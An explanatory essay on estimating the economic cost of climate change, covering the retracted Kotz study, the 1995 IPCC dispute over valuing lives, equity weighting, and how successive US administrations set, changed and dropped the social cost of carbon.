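### The Kotz study

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature*. They divided countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, and estimated how temperature and rainfall had affected each region's growth for up to ten years afterwards. They concluded that climate change would make world income 19 percent lower by mid-century than it would otherwise have been, with a likely range of 11 to 29 percent. With high emissions, the loss would reach 62 percent by 2100.

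The press reported the result widely, often as a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049, the figure Retraction Watch (2025) quotes. One of *Nature*'s reviewers had found the paper fairly convincing but admitted having "a hard time in believing the results", according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. The reviewer later approved the paper.

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, adopted the study's damage function seven months after the study was published. Banks and their supervisors use NGFS scenarios to assess how climate change could affect the financial system. NGFS (2024) reported that estimated losses in 2050 had risen from 2–5 percent of world output to 7–15 percent, depending on the scenario. Most of the increase in estimated damage from gradual warming came from the assumption that weather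 shocks have lasting effects.

Critics attacked the new figures from both directions. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* argued that they were drastically too low, partly because the function assumed smooth and gradual damage. Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, called the study fatally flawed and cited a long critique from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks.

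In August 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang reported in a *Nature* commentary that they had rerun the analysis, leaving out one country each time. Almost every omission made little difference, but leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the loss in 2050 from 19 to 6 percent and the loss in 2100 from 62 to 23 percent.

The Uzbek data showed output falling by almost 90 percent in 2000, but World Bank figures show no such collapse. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to the figures for 1995 to 1999, which someone had converted at market exchange rates without adjusting for local prices. Output therefore appeared to collapse in 2000, when the data switched to a different source. The fitting method gives extreme observations great weight, so a few enormous swings in one country could shape the result for the whole world.

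In a second commentary, published in *Matters Arising*, Schötz (2025), who also works at PIK, pointed out that the study's uncertainty estimates treated regions of the same country as independent, although they tend to boom and slump together. The part of their growth that the model left unexplained had an average correlation of 0.65. By the standard formula for an average, 20 regions with that correlation contain about as much information as one and a half independent ones. After correcting for this, Schötz found that the results were no longer statistically significant. Losses under high and low emissions, which became distinguishable in 2049 in the original study, remained indistinguishable through 2100.

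Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and revised their analysis, with the results in the last row.

| Version | Income loss by mid-century | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 11–29% |
| Original without Uzbekistan | 6% | |
| Authors' revision | 17% | 6–31% |

The revised loss is much closer to the original than to the critics' figure because the authors, besides repairing the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that straddled two data sources and controlled for economic trends unrelated to climate. Hsiang objected that they had changed the experiment to keep the answer. PIK replied that every change addressed a point the critics had raised, and that the new result depended less on Uzbekistan. The new controls may well be an improvement, but the authors chose them after seeing the result without them, so the 17 percent figure needs an independent test.

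Schötz was not satisfied either. The revision allowed for correlation only between regions up to 500 kilometers apart, on the grounds that there was little beyond that. But in the original model, Schötz had found a correlation of 0.66 between regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometers apart, almost the same as for closer ones. Schötz seems to have the stronger case here, since regions of a country share a government and a currency however far apart they are.

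*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction. The authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025, and said they would submit a new version for review.

### When an institution adopts one study

The NGFS published a wide confidence interval with the new losses and listed what the function left out, but it had no second function to use if this one failed. When the critiques appeared, NGFS (2024) added a notice to its scenario page that the authors had revised their work "with limited impacts on results". That was fair for the central estimate, but the low end of the range had dropped from 11 to 6 percent, and the critics did not accept the revision. After the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to be aware of it, set up an independent scientific advisory committee and promised a new method with the next long-term scenarios at the end of 2026. It had not published them by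 late October.

Leaving out one country at a time is a simple check, and the data and code were public, so any of the central banks could have run it before adopting the function. They seem to have relied on peer review. But reviewers rarely rerun an analysis, and they judge whether a paper deserves publication, which is a lower standard than being reliable enough for banks to plan around.

In the NGFS's defense, keeping its previous function would also have meant relying on a single study, which Wenz had co-written, and the NGFS thought that function more likely to underestimate the losses. Averaging several functions, as the US working group had done with DICE, PAGE and FUND, would have been safer, because an error in one of three equally weighted functions moves the average by only a third as much.

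Pooling studies gives less protection against an error in one of them than the number of studies suggests. When Howard and Sterner replaced the Kotz estimates, which came from one of the 38 studies in their meta-analysis, with the critics' corrected ones, the coefficient for harm to growth fell by almost half, from 1.997 to 1.045, and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated loss at 3 °C, excluding catastrophes but including harm to growth, fell from 9.2 to 6.3 percent.

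### The range in 2026

Other recent studies estimate losses at least as large as those in the retracted paper. *The macroeconomic impact of climate change* estimates damage from changes in global temperature, whereas most statistical studies use local temperature. For 3 °C of warming by 2100, it estimates output 53 percent below a baseline without further warming and a social cost of carbon above $1,200 a ton. Using global temperature may capture harm that local studies miss, because comparing places cannot detect damage that hits all of them at once. But there is only one global temperature per year, so the estimate rests on few independent observations.

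Australian researchers also estimated high losses, using a different method that allows extreme weather in one country to disrupt supply chains elsewhere. The Daily Climate's *Global economic losses from climate change may be far worse than predicted* gives their estimates as 16 percent of output per person at 2 °C and 40 percent at 4 °C. DICE gives 1.4 and 5.5 percent. The estimates at 2 °C differ more than tenfold, so the choice of method can greatly change the result even at temperatures where the DICE and Weitzman curves agree.

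*Recalibrating climate risk* recommends that the NGFS report damage as a range, such as 44 to 88 percent at 3 °C, and test its scenarios with several damage functions. It also warns that more data alone will not remove the uncertainty.

| Source | Loss of output at 3 °C |
|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3.1% |
| Howard and Sterner, best estimates | 7.1–12.6% |
| *The macroeconomic impact of climate change* | 53% |
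| *Recalibrating climate risk*, suggested range | 44–88% |

These figures differ in their baselines and in whether they include catastrophes or lasting harm to growth. A government looking for a damage estimate could still find published support for anything from 3 percent to more than half of world output. With emissions and the discount rate held fixed, the social cost of carbon rises roughly in proportion to the damage, so the choice of estimate can matter as much as the choice between a 2 and a 5 percent discount rate.

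Modelers are still trying to improve the evidence. *Developing data-driven damage and adaptation functions for Integrated Assessment Models* (de Bruin, Everett and Cassidy, 2026) estimates new regional functions because the existing ones relied on "severely limited or decades-old data". Economists do agree on the direction of policy. After the retraction, researchers who had surveyed hundreds of economists wrote in The Regulatory Review (*Economists Still Agree on Climate Change*) that an overwhelming majority expect large damages and think inaction would cost significantly more than action.

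## Whose losses count and at what value

Calculating a single loss for the whole world requires adding flooded farms in one country to flooded houses in another and deciding how to count deaths. Economists usually count deaths using the value of a statistical life (VSL). *The Use of Average Damages*, a passage in the IPCC's 2001 report, explains the method with a community of 100,000 people, each willing to pay $10 to reduce their risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million to prevent an average of one death, so the VSL is $1 million.

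Valuing lives by what people are willing to pay for safety gives lower values in poor countries, because people there have less money. In 1995, governments openly disputed these values in the IPCC.

### The dispute in Working Group III

As Working Group III, which dealt with economics, was finishing its part of the IPCC's Second Assessment Report, David Pearce of University College London, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol were helping to write its chapter on the "social costs" of climate change. The chapter's writers valued a life at about $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. They concluded that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause yearly damage worth 1.5 to 2 percent of world output, and that preventing the doubling would cost more than 2 percent.

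Fankhauser estimated climate damage at $181 billion a year in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and $89 billion everywhere else. The OECD had about a fifth of the world's population but two-thirds of the estimated damage, although most of the deaths would occur in developing countries.

Aubrey Meyer, who directed the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, campaigned against the chapter and alerted developing countries to it. The working group had commissioned a paper from the institute for a workshop on equity in Nairobi. Before the UN climate conference in Berlin in April 1995, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory".

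The working group met in Geneva from July 24 to 28 to approve a summary. The weekend before, Lean (1995) published the values in a British newspaper article, *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*. Meyer told Lean that governments were being asked to endorse "the economics of genocide". Sir Crispin Tickell, an adviser to the British prime minister, called the calculations "ludicrous".

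In Geneva, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru complained that the work "contained errors". Cuba rejected the text outright and Brazil lodged a formal protest, according to India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995). They wanted every life given the same value, preferably the higher one. Governments have to approve IPCC summaries line by line, so the objectors could block the text. But IPCC rules required the summary to reflect the chapter, whose authors refused to change it.

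The economist David Pearce told the journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, that the authors would neither revise the chapter nor apologize for it. David Pearce suggested that the IPCC could drop it instead. The meeting ended in deadlock, and the IPCC planned another in Montreal for October.

### The economists' defence and the critics' case

In his defence, the economist David Pearce said that a common value might be legitimate, but that the IPCC had not asked the authors for one and there was no scientific basis for valuing all lives at the higher level. Tol likewise replied that the IPCC's job was to review the literature.

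A more substantive reason economists use different values is that money has other uses. Suppose a poor country's clinics can prevent a death for $100,000. If its government spends $1.5 million to prevent one death by cutting emissions, it gives up the chance to save fifteen people.

That is a good argument if the poor country pays. In 1995, though, the main question was whether rich countries would reduce the emissions that endangered people elsewhere. In *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, Meyer and Cooper (1995) argued that the right measure of harm is the compensation people would accept for it. Villagers' income limits what they can pay a factory to stop polluting, but not what they could demand for putting up with the smoke. Asking only what they would pay assumes that the factory has a right to pollute.

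The critics seem to have the stronger argument here, but compensation is even harder to measure than willingness to pay. To price a case of malaria, Meyer and Cooper asked a small sample of people in Britain how much compensation they would accept for the increased risk. The answers ranged from £5,000 to £1 million, and Meyer and Cooper used the most common, £50,000.

The critics also made two objections that didn't depend on their ethics. First, the valuations assumed that the existing income gap would persist until 2050, while other IPCC work assumed that poor countries would grow richer, and richer people pay more for safety. Second, Fankhauser had made an arithmetical error. He measured China's damage, $16.7 billion, at local purchasing power but divided it by national income at market exchange rates, which gave a loss of 4.7 percent of income instead of the correct 0.7 percent. Tol conceded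 a "slip in the literature" that had survived many reviews. The critics deserve some credit for raising the error, because correcting it made poor countries' losses look smaller. Almost thirty years later, a similar mix-up of exchange rates and local prices distorted the Uzbek data in the Kotz study.

Meyer and Cooper then recalculated the damage in steps, keeping the earlier changes at each step. These are their central estimates, in billions of 1988 dollars a year.

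| | OECD | Rest of the world | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fankhauser's estimate | 181 | 89 | 270 |
| More warming, from climate feedbacks and cleaner air | 325 | 160 | 485 |
| Every life valued at $1.5 million | 325 | 514 | 838 |
| Other losses also valued at OECD rates | 325 | 1,217 | 1,542 |
| Malaria, malnutrition and forced migration added | 387 | 10,830 | 11,217 |

Valuing lives equally raised the world total by 73 percent. A similar increase would have raised the chapter's damage estimate from 1.5 to 2 percent of world output to between 2.6 and 3.5 percent, probably enough for damage to exceed the cost of prevention. Meyer thought the original comparison of the two amounted to advice to do little. David Pearce denied this, saying there was "plenty in our chapter to justify action".

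The largest increase came from the last step, where Meyer and Cooper assumed about five million extra deaths a year from malnutrition. They got this figure by halving another study's forecast, which is weak evidence for so large a number. Those deaths cost $7.5 trillion if each life is valued at $1.5 million, but $0.5 trillion at $100,000. The value assigned to each life therefore affects the total far more when the assumed death toll is high, which makes the ethical argument over that value hard to separate from the public health argument over how many people will die.

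### The wording governments accepted

Documents circulated before the Geneva meeting put the damage at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output. In the approved text, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, this became "a few per cent of world GDP", with a warning that the range of estimates was not a confidence interval. Governments also agreed to state that "There is no consensus about how to value statistical lives" and that life has meaning beyond its monetary value. They noted that virtually all the literature had valued lives in developing countries below those in developed ones.

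The text then covers two alternatives. Valuing every life at a global average could leave total damage unchanged but would greatly increase developing countries' share of it. Using the value typical of developed countries for every life would increase the total "several times".

Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* recounts that the authors eventually had to rewrite their analysis. But the estimates in the approved summary still rest on unequal values. The governments that objected got their objection included beside those estimates, but the summary does not give a recalculated total.

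A two-country example shows the effect of such a recalculation. Suppose a rich country has 100 million people with an average income of $60,000, and a poor one has 400 million with an average income of $4,000. Each year climate change kills one person in 10,000 in both countries, or 10,000 people in the rich country and 40,000 in the poor one. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is 25 times average income, which is $1.5 million in the rich country and $100,000 in the poor one.

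| Value given to each life | Rich country's loss | Poor country's loss | Total | Poor country's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on national income | $15 billion | $4 billion | $19 billion | 21% |
| Average value, $380,000 | $3.8 billion | $15.2 billion | $19 billion | 80% |
| Rich country's value, $1.5 million | $15 billion | $60 billion | $75 billion | 80% |

The average value leaves the total unchanged only because the risk is the same in both countries. If the poor country's risk is twice as high, the total is $23 billion with income-based values and $34 billion with the average. David Pearce had said that averaging the values would not change the study's overall conclusions much, which is true only if the risk does not fall too heavily on the poor. Three years later, Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce answered their critics in *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation*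 (1998) and reported that damage estimates were "quite sensitive" to assumptions about valuation and aggregation.

### What later IPCC reports recommended

In 2001 the IPCC noted that many analysts considered it unacceptable to value lives differently across countries for a policy that the international community decides together. It described using one average value for all countries, about 1 million euros, and suggested that this "may be a way to reflect the equal value of lives". The next assessment (IPCC 2007) used firmer language, describing the earlier report as having recommended uniform weights "in order to treat all human beings as equal".

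The older research was still in use. Another volume of the IPCC's 2007 assessment put the worldwide value of lives lost to climate change at $6 billion to $88 billion, citing studies that Tol and Fankhauser had published since 1995.

### Equity weighting

A common value of life treats deaths equally but leaves other losses alone. A lost harvest worth $500 still counts as $500, whether it belonged to a subsistence farmer or a millionaire. Equity weighting extends the correction to every kind of loss by counting a dollar lost by a poor person as more than a dollar lost by a rich one:

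D = Σ dᵢ × (Y / yᵢ)^η

Here dᵢ is the damage in country i in ordinary dollars, yᵢ is that country's income per person, and Y is a reference income that the analyst chooses. The exponent η is the elasticity of marginal utility from the Ramsey formula. It reduces the weight of losses to richer people alive at the same time, as it does for richer future generations in that formula.

In the two-country example, average income across both countries is $15,200. If the analyst uses that average as the reference and sets η at 1, losses in the poor country get a weight of 15,200 / 4,000 = 3.8, and losses in the rich country get a weight of about 0.25. The weighted value of a life is then $380,000 in both countries. If the analyst uses the rich country's income as the reference instead, the weights are 15 and 1, and the value is $1.5 million in both. The average and the higher value that delegates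 wanted in Geneva therefore reflect the same ethical weighting in different units, because a dollar lost in the poor country counts 15 times as much as a dollar lost in the rich country under either reference.

The choice of reference income matters a great deal when an analyst compares weighted damage with unweighted costs, because changing it rescales only the damage. If the analyst weights a policy's costs and benefits in the same way, the choice rescales both equally and does not affect the comparison. US guidelines that allowed agencies to use income weights therefore required them to weight all costs and benefits uniformly, as *Equity Weighting Increases the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024) explains.

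That article finds that income weighting would raise the US social cost of carbon by a factor of eight. This would increase the Biden administration's estimate from $190 to about $1,500 a ton. Britain's first official estimate used equity weights, and Germany's environment agency has also used them.

The exponent η also affects the discount rate. Setting it at 2, as Nordhaus did, heavily discounts damage to a richer future and so lowers the social cost of carbon. But applying the same η between countries would count a dollar lost in the poor country 225 times as much as one lost in the rich country. A modeler can avoid this by using one η across time and another across countries, but then has to explain why inequality between generations matters more than inequality between countries.

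Economists who oppose the weights usually answer that governments should choose the policies with the largest total benefit and deal with inequality separately, through taxes and transfers. In its 1995 summary, the IPCC accepted this separation only where effective institutions exist, or can be created, to redistribute the costs, and few such institutions exist between countries.

A harder objection is that no government uses these weights to decide its spending. If American officials counted a dollar in a poor country as 15 dollars at home, they would send much of the federal budget abroad. One reply is that people have a stronger duty not to harm strangers than to help them, so emissions call for weights that foreign aid does not. But the formula doesn't account for who caused a loss, so this reply needs an ethical theory beyond the weights themselves.

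### Global or domestic damage

A government can also give losses abroad a weight of zero. The US Government Accountability Office (2020), in *Social Cost of Carbon*, measured the effect by comparing two sets of official estimates from the same three models. At a 3 percent discount rate, a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 cost $50 in 2018 dollars if the estimate included damage worldwide and $7 if it included only damage in the United States. For a ton emitted in 2050, the figures were $82 and $11.

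General US guidance from 2003 directs agencies to focus on costs and benefits to American citizens and residents, and to report effects abroad separately. The case for this is that Americans elect the government and pay for its rules. If global benefits count, a rule that costs Americans $30 per ton of emissions prevented is justified by $50 per ton in benefits, even though Americans receive only $7 of that.

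The interagency working group that chose the global figure argued that American emissions cause damage around the world and that the United States cannot solve the problem alone. It also found few reliable estimates for single countries. A domestic figure can miss harm that starts abroad and reaches Americans through trade, as when a drought or flood interrupts a supply chain.

Reciprocity gives even a government that cares only about its own citizens a reason to use a global figure. Suppose seven countries each lose $7 from every ton emitted anywhere, for a total of $49 per ton, and each can prevent one ton for $20. If each counts only its own damage, none acts, because it would spend $20 to avoid a $7 loss. If all seven count the global damage, they all act, and each pays $20 and avoids $49 in losses because seven tons are prevented.

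But each country does better still if the other six cut and it doesn't. If only one country adopts the global figure, it loses $13 on the ton it cuts. To come out ahead, it has to persuade at least two others to cut that otherwise would not have, which brings its benefit to $21. It is hard to establish whether other governments respond this way, because a government that cuts emissions after another has done so may have had its own reasons. People who think that harm to foreigners matters in itself can support the global figure either way.

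## How the US government set, changed and dropped its carbon cost

Before 2008, federal agencies generally put no price on carbon dioxide when weighing the costs and benefits of a rule. That year the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit wrote that the value of lower emissions "is certainly not zero" and held that the highway safety agency had acted arbitrarily by leaving that value out of its analysis of fuel economy standards.

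Agencies then picked their own values. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) lists several of them. The Department of Transportation used $2 a ton for damage in the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. The Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20, and the EPA had preliminary figures of $40 and $68, depending on the discount rate. In 2009 the Obama administration convened the interagency group to replace these with one set of values.

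The table gives the central value for a ton emitted in 2020, as it stood after each later decision.

| Year | Central value | Discount rates | Damage counted | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 (2007 dollars) | 2.5%, 3%, 5% | Global | Interagency group |
| 2013 | $43 (2007 dollars) | 2.5%, 3%, 5% | Global | Interagency group |
| 2017–2020 | $7 (2018 dollars) | 3%, 7% | US only | EPA, under a presidential order |
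| 2021 | $51 (2020 dollars) | 2.5%, 3%, 5% | Global | Interagency group, reconvened |
| 2023 | $190 (2020 dollars) | 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% | Global | EPA |
| 2025 | None | 3%, 7% if a law requires an estimate | US only, unless a law requires more | White House budget office |

The first Biden value was the last Obama value adjusted for inflation. Small corrections in 2015 had lowered the 2013 value to $42 in 2007 dollars, which is about $50 in 2018 dollars and $51 in 2020 dollars.

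### Three models, three rates and a consensus

The Council of Economic Advisers and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, led the group. Six agencies and four other White House offices took part. The group began with interim values from published studies, which averaged $33 a ton at a discount rate of about 3 percent and $5 at about 5 percent. It chose the midpoint, $19, as its central value.

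For the 2010 values, the group set the climate sensitivity, the discount rates and the projections of population, income and emissions, and kept the modelers' other settings in DICE, PAGE and FUND. The runs produced 45 probability distributions, too many for officials to use, so the group combined them into one for each discount rate, giving every model and projection equal weight.

It published the average of each distribution and a fourth value, the 95th percentile at a 3 percent discount rate, to represent worse-than-expected damage. For a ton emitted in 2010, the four values were $5, $21, $35 and $65 in 2007 dollars.

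The group considered assigning probabilities to the five projections but found too little evidence to do it rigorously, so it weighted them equally. One projection assumed that greenhouse gases would level off at a fairly low concentration, as they might if countries everywhere adopted strong climate policies. It got a fifth of the weight, although nobody had judged it 20 percent likely.

The discount rates took more argument because OMB already had rules about them. Its Circular A-4, issued in 2003, covers the analysis of all major federal regulations and is the source of the 7 and 3 percent rates that US agencies long used. If a rule has important effects on later generations, an agency may also add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

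The group dropped the 7 percent rate, reasoning that it applies when a rule displaces investment, whereas the three models express climate damage as lost consumption. It kept 3 percent as the central rate. The 5 percent rate came from long-run stock returns of about 7 percent, minus tax, and was meant to cover the possibility that climate damage is largest when the economy is doing well.

To set the low rate, the group took into account Weitzman's finding that the effective discount rate falls with time when future rates are uncertain. Two statistical models of how interest rates drift gave effective rates of 2.2 and 2.8 percent, and the group used the average, 2.5 percent. The group said this rate also reflected ethical objections to rates of 3 percent or more.

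That remark suggests some accommodation, but the group conceded little to people who held those objections. It thought ethical arguments could justify rates from 1.4 to 3.1 percent, but found the lower end hard to defend and published no rate below 2.5 percent.

Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations during most of this work, later attributed the reluctance to revisit the rates to institutional inertia in *On Not Revisiting Official Discount Rates* (2014). Officials may also have hesitated partly because Circular A-4 applied to rules on everything from food safety to aviation, so a much lower rate for carbon would have raised the question of why all the other rules kept the old ones.

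The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later examined how the group had reached its decisions. GAO's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2014) describes the group as an informal body that made decisions by consensus and was not required to record its proceedings. Participants said the published document covered all the major issues and that they were generally satisfied with how it addressed their comments on drafts.

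GAO did not evaluate the quality of the approach, and the Institute for Energy Research compared GAO's review to a fourth grader's book report. The comparison is unkind but has some merit. GAO established that the participants had agreed and had written down the result, but without minutes, outsiders still can't tell which agency wanted which rate or what anyone gave up to reach agreement.

### The increase of 2013

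The group had promised to revisit its values within about two years, or when the modelers released substantially new versions. By 2013 all three models had new versions, and the group reran them with the same discount rates, projections and climate sensitivity. The value for a ton emitted in 2020 rose 65 percent, from $26 to $43.

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2013) explains the changes to the models. DICE and PAGE now calculated the damage from rising seas explicitly, and the oceans in DICE absorbed less carbon, which left more of it in the air. Much of the increase in FUND's estimate came from a correction that capped the savings on winter heating, which could previously grow without limit as the world warmed.

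None of this increase came from the inputs the group had chosen. The modelers had used their own judgement in revising the damage functions, but they published the new versions before the group adopted them, so officials had little room to steer the result.

The size of the increase still drew attention, and OMB invited public comments. It received 140 distinct submissions, as well as more than 39,000 form letters that supported the update. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Response to Comments* (2015) records conflicting objections. Some commenters quoted Pindyck to argue that the damage functions had no foundation. Others wanted the group to drop DICE and PAGE, which they said understated how much carbon dioxide helps crops grow. Another thought the damages in FUND were too low to be consistent with climate science. The group kept all three models and said it would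 ask the National Academies for advice.

In their final report, published in January 2017, the National Academies recommended splitting the calculation into four modules (population and economy, climate, damages, and discounting) so that specialists in each subject could update their own part. They recommended using the Ramsey formula to calculate the discount rate from projected economic growth. They also called for a new estimate roughly every five years, with peer review and public comment on each draft and regular review by an independent scientific panel.

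### The cut under the first Trump administration

Two months later President Trump disbanded the group that was supposed to carry out this advice. In the same order, he told agencies to use the best available science and to follow Circular A-4 when they priced greenhouse gases. The EPA reran the same three models, counting only damage within the United States and using discount rates of 3 and 7 percent.

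The cut came from the narrower scope and a higher discount rate, not from new science. The narrower scope alone accounts for the drop from $50 to $7 that GAO reported. In a 2019 rule on power plants, also raising the discount rate to 7 percent brought the value down to about $1.

Both administrations relied on Circular A-4. The EPA had the stronger argument on scope, because the circular puts effects on Americans first, while the Obama group had the stronger argument on the discount rate, because the circular ties the 7 percent rate to rules that displace private investment. But OMB staff told GAO that the circular gives agencies flexibility on both points, so neither administration clearly broke the rules.

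The EPA still published supplementary calculations based on global damage. At a 3 percent discount rate, these gave $55 to $66 a ton for emissions between 2025 and 2035, the same as the disbanded group's figures in 2018 dollars. Anyone who disagreed with the new scope could use the old values in the analysis and check whether the rule's benefits still exceeded its costs.

The low values could also be a legal weakness. In 2018, the Bureau of Land Management used the EPA's domestic value for methane when it repealed most of a rule against wasting gas on public land. A federal court in California struck down the repeal in 2020, partly because the Bureau had relied on that value.

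OMB staff told GAO in 2020 that they had no specific plans to implement the National Academies' advice and that no federal agency was responsible for doing so.

### From $51 to $190

President Biden reestablished the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases in January 2021. A month later, its *Technical Support Document* (2021) reissued the Obama administration's values, adjusted for inflation. These were meant to be temporary, and the group promised a full update by January 2022, according to the American Economic Association.

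Republican-led states sued over the estimate. *Social Cost of Carbon Is a Case Study on Courts, Executive Orders* presents the litigation as a chance to clarify the estimate's legal status, but the courts mostly avoided the question. In February 2022, a federal judge in Louisiana barred agencies from using the estimate, and an appeals court suspended that order a month later. The suits eventually failed because the states could not show that the estimate itself had harmed them. Opponents would have to wait and challenge a particular rule that relied on it.

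The EPA published its own estimate first, in November 2023, with a central value of $190 a ton, alongside a rule on methane from oil and gas operations. It had replaced the three old models with the modular approach that the National Academies recommended. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), Maureen Cropper, an outside reviewer who had co-chaired the Academies' committee, called the result a "huge advance" and said that it followed all of the committee's short-term recommendations.

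Only a comparison at the same discount rate shows how much of the increase came from science. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Social Cost of Carbon Gets an Interim Update* gives the 2021 value as $51 at 3 percent and $76 at 2.5 percent. For a ton emitted in 2030, at 2.5 percent, the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives $89 in the 2021 estimates and $140 in the 2023 estimates, so the new models multiplied the value by about 1.6. Applying that factor to the $76 splits the increase into three steps.

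| Step | Value per ton | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 estimate at 3% | $51 | |
| Lower the rate to 2.5% | $76 | × 1.5 |
| Switch to the new models | about $120 | × 1.6 |
| Lower the rate to 2% | $190 | × 1.6 |

In proportional terms, about a third of the increase came from the new models and two-thirds from lower discount rates. The split is approximate because the EPA also let its discount rates vary with economic growth instead of keeping them constant.

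There were also economic reasons for the lower rate. OMB had based its 3 percent rate on the average return on government bonds over the thirty years before 2003, and returns fell sharply afterward. An administration of either party could have updated the rate by the same reasoning and arrived closer to 2 percent, the median recommendation in Drupp's survey of specialists. In 2023, OMB revised Circular A-4 to recommend 2 percent for long-term effects, and global rather than domestic values for greenhouse gases. But the official rates had stood for twenty years, and the officials who made these changes worked for a president who wanted stronger climate rules.

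### The memo of May 5, 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump disbanded the group again, restored the 2003 version of Circular A-4 as the standard for such estimates, and told the EPA to consider eliminating the carbon value. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that Sunstein had once run, turned this into instructions for agencies. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) announced that it was no longer federal policy "to maintain a uniform estimate" of the harm from greenhouse gases.

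Before 2009 there was no uniform estimate either, but agencies were free to make their own. Clark's instructions were designed to stop most of them from doing so. He told each agency to first check whether a statute requires it to consider greenhouse gases, and to remove them from its decisions if none does. If one does, the agency should do only the minimum required and normally count only domestic effects. Where court rulings require it to quantify emissions, it should report the tons but not convert them into dollars. Clark expected agencies to need a monetary estimate in "few to none" of their decisions.

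Clark also told agencies to consult the Department of Justice if an appeals court had held that a statute requires such calculations. The consultation was to cover "nonacquiescence", in which the government declines to apply an appeals court's ruling beyond the case at hand. Clark named no case, but the 2008 fuel economy decision is an obvious candidate.

The justification was uncertainty. Clark argued that dollar figures for climate damage would mislead the public and lead officials to weigh very uncertain amounts against concrete costs. He listed eight uncertainties, starting with whether human emissions are changing the climate at all and ending with "What appropriate discount rates to use." The others included future economic growth, population and technology.

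The discount rate does not belong on this list. Unlike future population, which can eventually be counted, it is largely a value judgment, and this government had already made it. The same memo requires any remaining estimates to follow the 2003 circular, which sets rates of 3 and 7 percent. If disagreement over the rate were enough to rule out an estimate, agencies would also have to stop pricing the long-term benefits of flood defenses and safe nuclear waste storage.

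Clark's stronger argument is that compliance costs are known more precisely than climate damage. A carmaker can estimate the price of a cleaner engine to within a fairly narrow range, whereas Moore and colleagues' range for the social cost of carbon runs from $32 to $874. A single central value hides that uncertainty. But the Obama group had published four values partly for this reason, and agencies could have shown a wider range. Leaving the damage out amounts to valuing it at zero, which is below even Moore and colleagues' low figure of $32. A government that distrusts damage estimates could instead do as Britain does and value carbon by what it costs to meet its own emissions targets.

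### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The new policy faced its largest test in February 2026, when the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding had obliged the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles, and the EPA also rescinded all the vehicle standards that depended on it. The agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles in order to address global climate change.

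The EPA still published a cost-benefit analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares it with the agency's analyses of the vehicle standards it adopted in 2024. The figures below cover 2027 to 2055 at a 3 percent discount rate. Those for the 2024 standards are combined totals for two sets, one for cars and lighter trucks and one for heavy trucks.

| | Adopting the standards, 2024 | Repealing them, 2026 |
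|---|---|---|
| Change in emissions | 8.2 billion tons less | 8.3 billion tons more |
| Climate damage | Priced | Not priced |
| Health effects of other air pollution | Priced | Not priced |
| Net benefit | $2.28 trillion (2022 dollars) | −$180 billion to +$920 billion (2024 dollars) |

The EPA first estimated that the country would gain from adopting the standards, and later estimated, in three of four scenarios, that it would gain from repealing them. The analyses are hard to compare directly because Congress ended tax credits for electric vehicles between them and the EPA also changed other assumptions.

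A rough calculation shows that including the missing carbon value could have turned a net gain into a loss. At $7 a ton, the 8.3 billion extra tons of emissions cost about $58 billion, which hardly affects the more favorable scenarios. At $51 they cost $423 billion, and the best scenario still shows a net gain of about $500 billion. At $190 they cost nearly $1.6 trillion, and all four scenarios show a loss. The best scenario breaks even at about $111 a ton. These figures ignore inflation and the timing of the emissions, but the differences between them are too large for that to matter much.

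The dispute over inputs continued after the government dropped the carbon value. The EPA's four scenarios differ only in their assumptions about fuel. Two use a government forecast of fuel prices, and two assume that oil falls to $47 a barrel. In one scenario of each pair, the EPA counted drivers' extra fuel costs for only the first two and a half years. Together these choices change the result by $1.1 trillion, more than twice as much as a carbon value of $51 would. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could ask the EPA to test rising oil prices, count fuel costs over a longer period, and put a dollar value on the effects on health and climate.

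The federal withdrawal does not bind the states. In 2020 GAO found that agencies in California, Minnesota and New York had developed their own carbon cost estimates, largely based on the Obama-era ones.

### How political the number was

People who think the carbon cost was always political have a good deal of evidence. It rose under presidents who wanted climate rules and fell under the one who did not. The cut after 2017 came entirely from newly chosen inputs, as did most of the increase in 2023. The 2013 change was the only large one that kept the same chosen inputs, and it also suited the president at the time. Even the original group, which had the most academic procedure, settled several questions by compromising between competing positions.

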